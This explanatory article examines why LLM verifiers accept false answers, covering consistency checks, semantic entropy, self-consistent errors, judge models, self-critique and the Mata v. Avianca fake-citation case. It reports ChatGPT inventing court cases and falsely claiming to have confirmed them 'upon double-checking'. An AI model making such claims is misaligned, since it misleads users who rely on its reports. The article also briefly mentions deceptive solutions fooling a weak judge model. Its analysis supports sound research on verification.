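# Why LLM verifiers accept false answers: consistency checks and checks against the world

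## What a verifier is given and what its approval can show

Large language models (LLMs) produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, which doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Many systems built on them therefore add a step that accepts or rejects each answer before anyone acts on it. The model that produces the answer is the *generator*, and the procedure that accepts or rejects it is the *verifier*. A verifier can be a vote over repeated answers, a second model acting as judge, a database search, or a test run of a program. Whether it can catch a false statement depends mostly on what information it can compare the statement with. If it has only text from language models to compare against, it can approve a false answer that the models share.

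*Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in Manhattan federal court, produced a well-documented example in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents that would save the claim. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reviewed the prompts and found that the chatbot had answered each request for case law with made-up cases. Schwartz included several of them in a March 1 court filing. The best known is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

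Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. The replies, which he gave the court as screenshots, were that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial databases of American law. When he asked for a source, Above the Law (2023) reports, he received a legal citation, which was more text from the same program. One reply included an apology for earlier confusion and a claim to have confirmed the case "upon double-checking". Simon Willison objected in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that ChatGPT could not double-check anything and was producing the sort of sentence that commonly follows the question "are you sure?".

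It is not clear when Schwartz asked. In his May 25 affidavit, he suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases in court. In his June 6 declaration, he said that he had asked after the judge's May 4 order, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith. So the case is good evidence that a lawyer could get a "yes" just by asking, but it doesn't reliably show that the "yes" misled him into filing.

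Avianca's lawyers searched Westlaw for the case and did not find it. When they entered its docket number in PACER, the federal courts' public records system, they got a different case. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the ruling was not authentic and that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The cited page of the law reports is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court. Schwartz admitted to the judge that he too had entered the citation and found nothing. He still stood by the case because he took ChatGPT for something "like a super search engine" and, as Fortune (2023) reported, believed that it was drawing on a source he could not reach. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

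### Three kinds of check

Schwartz's question to ChatGPT was a *consistency check* because it compared model output only with other model output or with the model's own judgement. More elaborate versions sample twenty answers to the same question and keep the most common one, or ask a second model to grade the answer. These checks still rely only on model output, however many models take part. A judge that sees the claim but no outside evidence is called *reference-free*.

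A *direct check* means running, looking up or measuring the thing a claim is about. Examples are running a program on a list to see whether it sorts the list, and searching for *Varghese* in the court's own docket, where the case would have to appear if it existed.

A *document check* compares the claim with a text that the generator did not write, and *Mata* shows why a lookup cannot always replace it. Castel found that the fake *Varghese* opinion cited some genuine decisions, with the right names and page numbers. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule for which *Varghese* cites it. A search for the citation would have found the case. To find the error, somebody has to read the ruling and check for *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another text true.

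The kind of check depends on what the verifier is given, not on what program performs it. An LLM given the text of *Rimstat* is carrying out a document check. When a user asks the same LLM whether *Rimstat* sounds right, without supplying the text, it is carrying out a consistency check. The wording of the verdict doesn't show which kind of check was done, since a program can write "upon double-checking" without having consulted anything. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use in training, also sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. They conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the family of technique it belongs to. Many of the verifiers in their survey have an answer key, which a user in Schwartz's position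 lacks. The key stands in for the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer as someone has established it independently of the models.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between two accounts of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines a coherence theory as one in which a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. In a correspondence theory, according to the same encyclopedia's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* (2002), truth consists in a relation to reality. Whichever theory is right, a consistency check tests for coherence, while people usually want to know whether an answer corresponds to reality.

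### Contradiction and agreement

Checking for coherence can catch some false text. A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong with the fake *Varghese* opinion without searching a database. The opinion begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes a living plaintiff, Anish Varghese, whom an airline turned away from an overbooked flight. It also places his bankruptcy under one chapter of the bankruptcy code and later, without explanation, under another.

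Agreement among answers does not show that they are true, even though disagreement can show that some are false. Suppose a question has a single correct answer, and ten samples from a model divide by meaning into groups of six, three and one. At most one group is right, so a verifier can tell that at least four answers are false without knowing the subject. If all ten agree, they are either all right or all false, and the agreement alone does not settle which. Comparing the answers therefore cannot distinguish a right answer from a *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer that one model repeats in the same meaning across all its samples. Nor can it distinguish a right answer from a *false consensus*, in which every judge on a panel accepts the same false claim. The invented cases in *Mata* partly supported one another in this way. *Varghese* quotes a ruling that does not exist at the place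 cited, and *Petersen v. Iran Air*, also invented, cites itself as precedent.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a philosophy paper, finds the same asymmetry in a different problem, how to tell whether a model's internal states represent what it takes to be true. The paper points out that one can test a set of claims for coherence without knowing whether any of them are true, which makes the method attractive. But properties other than truth also pass the test. One of the paper's examples is being believed by most Westerners. A model whose answers tracked that property could be consistent, and would be wrong wherever most Westerners are.

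Some research suggests that consistency is evidence of correctness. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, proposes the hypothesis that "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". It argues that the vast majority of what a model learns from is correct, so a model that becomes consistent should mostly settle on correct answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers some experimental support. In its experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model judged solutions written by the far more capable GPT-5. When the small model graded the solutions directly, deceptive ones fooled it. A different score ranked honest solutions above deceptive ones. This score measured how much more probable the small model found the solutions together than one at a time. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

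None of this contradicts the point about ten matching answers. That point is about logic, while the hypothesis is about how often agreement and truth occur together. They may often do so where the training text is plentiful and sound, but seldom where it is sparse or repeats a popular mistake. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) suggests linking the two by fixing in advance the propositions that someone has already established and requiring everything else to cohere with them. That would help, but it relies on outside input.

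### Accept rates and precision

How much an approval is worth is therefore a matter of measurement, and three numbers are enough to work it out. Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, the share of its answers that are true. The *true accept rate*, *T*, is the share of true answers that the verifier accepts. The *false accept rate*, *F*, is the share of false answers that it accepts. The quantity a user cares about is *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are true:

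$$\text{precision} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

The numerator is the number of true answers the verifier accepts, and the denominator is the number of all answers it accepts. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, 700 true and 300 false. A verifier with *T* = 0.9 accepts 630 of the true ones. If *F* = 0.6, it also accepts 180 false ones, and precision is 630/810, or 0.78. If *F* = 0.1, it accepts 30 false ones, and precision is 630/660, or 0.95.

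Both verifiers recognise nine true answers in ten. Someone who tried them out only on answers known to be correct could not tell them apart, yet one lifts reliability from 0.70 to 0.78 and the other to 0.95. The formula is easier to reason with in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{T}{F}$$

An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is true by *T*/*F*, which is 1.5 for the lenient verifier and 9 for the strict one. When *T* equals *F*, the multiplier is 1 and the approval carries no information, however often the verifier accepts true answers. The extreme case is a verifier that accepts every answer, true or false.

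The table shows these cases for the generator that is right 70% of the time, and adds a strict verifier. The last column gives the share of all verdicts, both acceptances and rejections, that are correct.

| Verifier | *T* | *F* | Share of answers accepted | Precision | Share of verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lenient towards errors | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
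| Catches most errors | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Rejects nearly everything | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

A verifier's accuracy, usually meaning its share of correct verdicts, is a bad guide here because the verifier with perfect precision has the lowest accuracy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks. They propose using *verifier gain* instead, which is precision minus the generator's accuracy. The gain is 0.08 for the lenient verifier above and 0.25 for the one that catches most errors. They tested the measure on 144 pairings of models, letting the generator try again until the verifier accepted, up to ten times. The calculated gain predicted the real improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

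The case in the bottom row of the table occurs in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write small programs to check the work of LLM agents, and every model's checkers were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions, depending on the model. On one group of tasks, the checkers from GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attacks designed to fool them, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. An approval from such a verifier can be trusted, but the verifier rejects most valid solutions, and its low *F* alone would not show this.

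Gupta and Joshi report error rates for verifiers checking real answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. One LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker, which compares the final answer with a key, accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. With the 70% generator, the LLM verifier's precision would be about 0.85 and the rule-based checker's would be 1. The comparison favors the rule-based checker because it uses the answer key, and a user who had the key would not need to ask the question.

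Making more attempts does not compensate for a high *F*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates the chance of ending with a correct answer when the generator makes *N* independent attempts and the system picks at random among those the verifier accepts. This chance is the precision multiplied by the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. More attempts raise that probability but leave the precision unchanged. With the lenient verifier and a question the generator gets right seven times in ten, the chance of a correct answer is 0.63 for one attempt, 0.75 for two and 0.77 for three, and it never passes 0.78. One attempt does worse than using no verifier, because the verifier rejects some right answers and the system then submits nothing.

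Repeating the check has a limit too. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a system that returns an answer only after several checks have all accepted it. If some false answers fool the verifier every time, extra checks remove only the others. Suppose a fifth of the false answers are of this kind. Then, for the generator that is right 70% of the time, repeated checks cannot raise precision above 0.92, even if the verifier never rejects a true answer. Han supports the theory with simulated data only, so how large this fraction is in practice remains to be measured.

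As Han stresses, *F* therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier. A judge may catch random or planted mistakes very well and still miss the mistakes its generator tends to make, which are the only ones it will meet in use. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that the difficulty of the problem governs how often a verifier recognises a correct answer, while the ability of the generator governs how often the verifier detects a wrong one. Stronger generators make errors that are harder to see. For one reference-free verifier in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator improved, so *F* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If *T* had stayed at 0.9, the verifier's approval would have nearly tripled the odds that an answer was true with the weaker generator, but raised them by only about 8% with the stronger one.

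## Agreement among repeated answers from one model

The easiest consistency check to run is to ask one model the same question several times and compare the answers. The answers can differ because the model gives each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) a probability at every step, and the software that runs the model draws a token according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw leans towards likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, unlikely tokens come up more often. People use this check in the hope that a fact the model has learned well will stay the same across samples, while an invented detail will change.

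### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used repeated sampling to get better answers to reasoning problems. They showed the model a few worked examples, so that it would write out its reasoning before answering, and sampled 40 solutions to each problem. They then ignored the reasoning and kept the final answer that came up most often:

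$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here *m* is the number of samples and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the final answer of sample *i*. The sum counts the samples that end in answer *a*, and arg max picks the answer with the highest count.

In one example problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? Greedy decoding produced 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25.

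On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller on some other tests, such as CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. Five or ten samples gave most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples behind the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. The vote can therefore be used as a verifier that accepts an answer when enough samples agree on it.

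The method assumes that correct solutions agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains why this can work even for a weak model. If a model is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough sample is almost always right. If it is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote as long as the wrong answers are spread out. For example, if the other 70% of samples divide evenly among ten wrong answers, each gets 7%. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

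Extra samples do harm when the model's most likely answer is false. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the false one 60% of the time. The majority answer is then false with probability 0.68 for five samples, 0.79 for fifteen and 0.90 for forty-one. Someone watching the count would see the false answer take a steady lead and could easily mistake that for confirmation.

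This happens because a vote estimates which answer the model is most likely to give. More samples make the estimate more precise, but the vote doesn't compare any answer with the correct one. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, stepping on it ten times produces ten matching wrong weights. The readings show that the scale is consistent, but checking its accuracy requires a known weight.

Weighting the votes does not help much. Wang and colleagues weighted each solution by the probability the model had assigned to it, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count. The scores were close because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model. None beat plain majority voting after a correction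 for the number of comparisons. Weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

Althoubi also tested the assumption that wrong answers scatter. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out long working before they answer. He switched this mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn independently were more likely to match with reasoning on. The assumption therefore holds less well for models that reason at length. The overall harm to voting was smaller than this would suggest, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems left for the vote to decide by a factor of 2.7.

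### Scoring answers that cannot be counted

A vote needs short final answers that either match or don't. Two biographies of the same person can state the same facts in different words, so a vote can't compare them. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead checks a response one sentence at a time. It samples 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1 and measures how well each sentence of the original fits with each new response.

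They tried five ways of measuring the fit. Some compare wording, and one uses a small model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction. The simplest to explain asks an LLM whether a sampled response supports the sentence. A "yes" counts 0, a "no" counts 1 and any other reply counts 0.5. The score of sentence *i* is the average over the *N* samples:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

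If 15 of the 20 samples support a sentence and five do not, the score is 0.25. If all 20 support it, the score is 0, which the method treats as factual.

To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% of the sentences were accurate. They report that SelfCheckGPT identified the false sentences considerably better than methods that rely on the model's token probabilities. However, the test favours SelfCheckGPT because GPT-3 had made up the whole text of many articles, and repeated sampling most easily exposes life stories that the model invents afresh each time.

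Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings more directly. They first sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1. They then group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. In their experiments GPT-3.5 judged the entailments. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if nothing matches. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

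$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The full version computes *p*(*c*) from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in group *c*. A simpler version uses the share of samples that fall in the group. It performs about as well and also works when a provider does not disclose the probabilities.

Ten answers that split into groups of four, three and three have an entropy of 1.09. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten mean the same, they form one group with *p*(*c*) = 1, and because ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 whether the answers are true or false.

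The grouping step can cause errors of its own. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### What spread detects

Researchers usually compare detectors by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector below 0.5 tends to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. AUROC covers every possible cut-off between accepting and rejecting, so it does not show how often a verifier with a particular cut-off would accept a false answer.

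Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average was 0.69 for entropy computed on the wording without grouping answers by meaning, 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The classifier did worse when the questions differed from those in its training data, while semantic entropy needs no training examples.

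Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of error, which they call *confabulations*. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. When a model has no settled answer, its sampled answers vary, and that variation is a good warning even if each answer sounds confident.

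*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, got wrong. The answer was B, but the model produced D and gave each token a probability close to 1. Five further samples came out as D, A, B, D and C. (The two measurements must have used different sampling settings, since otherwise almost every sample would have been D.) Because the samples disagreed so much, the question was passed to a bigger model, which correctly answered B. A majority vote over the five samples would have returned the wrong answer, D.

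The warning also works for longer texts from a stronger model. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They broke the biographies into 150 factual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and measured how far these agreed with the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A system can decline the questions with the highest entropy, which raises its accuracy on the rest.

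### Errors that every sample shares

Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help with answers that are consistently wrong, for instance because the model learned a common misconception from its training data. They thought confabulations made up a main share of the errors because semantic entropy beat detectors that could also pick up other kinds of error. That conclusion depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model hardly varied its answer in either case.

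Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models repeat the same wrong answer to ordinary trivia questions (from TriviaQA) and science questions (from SciQ). They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same, and otherwise as inconsistent.

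As the models got larger, inconsistent errors fell markedly, while self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. This trend affects any verifier that accepts an answer only when all the samples agree. It accepts every self-consistent error and rejects all the others, so its false accept rate *F* is the self-consistent share of the errors.

In a hypothetical example, a smaller model answers 1,000 questions and makes 300 errors, 100 of them self-consistent, so *F* is 0.33. A larger model makes 150 errors, again with 100 self-consistent, so *F* is 0.67. If the verifier accepts 90% of the true answers in both cases, it raises reliability from 0.70 to 0.86 for the smaller model, but only from 0.85 to 0.88 for the larger one. The larger model is still the better choice, but it gains much less from the check because most of its errors are self-consistent, and the check cannot detect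 those.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether other detectors do better. For each model, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. Two detectors use no labelled data. One averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict whether an answer is right from the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

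| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
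| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy drops from one of the better detectors to about chance level on self-consistent errors, where its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 across the four models tested.

This drop is partly built into the experiment. Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by whether the samples agreed, then scored them with a measure of that same agreement, so a self-consistent error has an entropy at or near 0 by construction. Some correct answers vary a little and can therefore look more suspicious than these errors, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors get worse even though they do not compare samples. A probe with access to the hidden states, for example, separates these errors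 from correct answers less accurately than it separates other errors.

The counts also depend on the sampling settings. A temperature of 0.5 produces less variety than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used, so some wrong answers that were consistent at 0.5 might have varied at 1. The models date from 2024, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued in the far larger systems of 2026. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often suggests that the problem persists. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but they did not test either.

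Adding a second model gave the largest gains. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe works from its hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{generator}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second model}}$$

They chose the weight λ by trying values between 0 and 1 on validation data. For Qwen2.5-7B on the self-consistent errors in SciQ, the generator's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the generator's own hidden states added nothing.

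Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to their models seldom sharing these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes an audit by Ding that found confident errors recurring across providers. The probes also relied on some ground truth, which a plain consistency check lacks, because they were trained on answers that an LLM had marked right or wrong using an answer key.

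### Varying the question

If a wrong answer depends on the question's wording, sampling the same wording again will not reveal the error. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo whether 3691 is a prime number, which it is. The model kept answering no, but it answered yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 were itself and one. The repeated wrong answers did give different reasons. One listed 7 and 13 as divisors and another listed 7 and 19, so a check that compared the reasons as well as the verdicts could have caught the error without a new question.

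One method has an LLM write ten rewordings of a question and discard any that change its meaning. The generator answers the rest. The score is the share of the new question-answer pairs that differ in meaning from the original pair. On 500 questions about prime numbers, the AUROC was 0.659 with plain resampling and 0.994 with this method. On 500 questions about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, it rose from 0.561 to 0.997.

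These two tests are artificial. The right answer is always yes for the primes and always no for the senators, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers themselves. The gains were modest on answers that the model had produced to open questions. The AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions, two standard question-answering datasets. Adding answers from a second model raised the AUROC to as much as 0.88 on HotpotQA but hardly changed it on Natural Questions. The gain also depends on the generator. On the senator questions, the rewording check's detection accuracy was 97.0% with gpt-3.5-turbo and only 61.6% with GPT-4.

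Rewording a question can only expose errors that depend on its wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change with the prompt from errors that persist across prompts. In its example, Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, both get a medical question wrong. Llama3-8B-Instruct gives the same wrong answer consistently, while Llama3-8B's answer is unstable, a difference that a standard benchmark would not record. The paper compares persistent errors to spreading misinformation, because there is no underlying uncertainty for a check to detect.

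Another approach keeps the question the same and changes the rest of the prompt. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 samples. One asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). They then added misleading material to the prompt, such as a conversation in which several other agents agreed on the wrong answer, Jacob Palis. Accuracy on the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. Perfect agreement among samples was therefore little indication that the model would keep its answer under pressure.

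To predict which answers would hold, they asked the model about related facts. For Viana, these could include other parts of his career. Their *neighbour-consistency* score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers the *m* related questions correctly:

$$S = \hat{p}(\text{target correct}) \times \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(\text{neighbour}_i\ \text{correct})^{1/m}$$

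If the model always gets the main question right and gets three related questions right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.71. If it never gets one of the related questions right, the score is 0.

Xu and colleagues compared the questions in the top and bottom 35% by this score. The model had initially answered all of them correctly and consistently. When other agents pushed a wrong answer or talked about the wrong person, Qwen3 lost 17.6% of its accuracy in the top group and 28.8% in the bottom group. For the top and bottom 5%, the losses were 12.3% and 51.0%, though each of these groups had only 36 questions. The pattern held in all four models they tested and in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with no clear sign that the gap narrowed in the larger Qwen2.5 models.

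The score measures how robust a correct answer is, but it cannot yet be used to detect false ones. Calculating it requires an answer key for the main question and all the related ones, and Xu and colleagues did not test it on false answers. A rule that accepted only answers that survive misleading prompts would have rejected about two thirds of the true answers in their first experiment. The rule would be useful only if it rejected a larger share of false answers, and whether it would is unknown. A popular misconception might survive well, since the model may have learned many related claims that fit with it.

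*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that models that answer related questions more consistently can also make more errors. The study measured how consistently models apply a medical concept across related prompts and how prone they are to mistakes documented in earlier work. Across 440 pairs of model and concept, higher consistency was associated with more of these mistakes, even after controlling for the models' scores on medical benchmarks. The pattern came mainly from differences between models. Within a single model, consistency about a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

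## One model judging an answer without outside evidence

A judge reads the answer itself, whereas repeated sampling only compares answers with each other. In the simplest setup, the judge is an LLM that receives the question and the answer and returns a verdict. Lu and colleagues, who proposed verifier gain, told each judge that it was a teacher marking a student's work. They asked it to check that the answer was factually accurate, that the reasoning was sound and that the answer fully addressed the question. The judge wrote out an analysis and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

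A reference-free judge has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training, and the generator learned from much the same kind of text. The judge can look for faults inside the answer, such as a step that doesn't follow or a total that contradicts an earlier line. It can also work out its own answer and compare the two. Case studies in *Variation in Verification* suggest that judges tend to do this.

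Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts another answer only if it matches its own. If each question has one right answer, the judge accepts a true answer whenever it gets the question right, and accepts a false answer only when it makes the same mistake. When the judge and the generator are the same model, the judge's answer is one more sample from that model. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the judge will accept that answer about 60% of the time. It will nearly always accept a self-consistent error, which the model repeats in almost every sample.

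### How a judge comes to accept a false answer

A judge may accept a false answer because it lacks the knowledge to check it. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, the name and the court were plausible, and a model with no record of the court's rulings had nothing to check them against. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), as cited in *Variation in Verification*, found that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself. A more knowledgeable judge may therefore help. A correct reference answer in the prompt may also help, but someone has to supply it, and the judge is then no longer reference-free.

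The judge may instead consistently give the same wrong answer as the generator. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo kept denying that 3691 is prime. A judge running on the same model would probably have agreed, and it could have offered a false divisor as proof. Longer reasoning does little to correct a misconception that the judge and generator share, but a judge trained differently might not have it.

A persuasive explanation can also lead a judge to accept a false answer that it would have rejected without the explanation. It may help to hide the explanation, or to have the judge solve the problem before reading it.

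A developer can tell these causes apart by asking the judge the question several times without showing it the answer being judged. Replies that vary widely suggest missing knowledge, while the same wrong reply every time suggests a shared misconception. If the judge answers correctly on its own but still accepts the false answer, something in that answer's text has swayed it.

### Self-critique

In self-critique, the generator judges its own answer and then revises it, often several times. Early reports were positive, and one claimed an "emergent property of self-reflection in LLMs". In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4's self-critique on puzzles whose solutions a short program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of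 a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, the task is to plan how to rearrange a set of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, the next prompt included its criticism and all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program judged the solution by evaluating the expression, checking every link or running the plan. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved in each case.

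| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges, says only that the answer is wrong | Program judges, reports the first error | Program judges, same prompt each time, 15 attempts | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

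Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks. Two of the drops were only a few problems in a hundred, but the drop in graph colouring was large. The Blocksworld score rose by 15 points, but every version that used a program as judge improved it by more.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a correct check, since repeating the original prompt did about as well as feeding back criticism. In their Blocksworld results, however, reporting the first error raised the score from 60 to 87.

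They also measured GPT-4's verdicts separately. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and accepted 25 of 382 invalid ones. The true accept rate *T* was therefore 0.04 and the false accept rate *F* was 0.07, so an approval made a colouring slightly less likely to be right. The criticisms often cited links that were not in the graph. In Blocksworld, *T* was 0.85 and *F* was 0.19. (The paper's overall accuracy for Blocksworld, 71.8%, implies more errors than these two rates do, so at least one of the figures must be off.)

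The Game of 24 result is more puzzling. With *T* at 0.79 and *F* at 0.10, an approval should multiply the odds that an answer is right by more than seven, yet the self-critique loop did no better than a single attempt. Those rates come from a separate test in which a quarter of the solutions were valid, compared with 5% of GPT-4's first guesses, so they may not hold for the answers the loop produced. This may partly explain the result. Misleading criticism can also steer later attempts away from a right answer.

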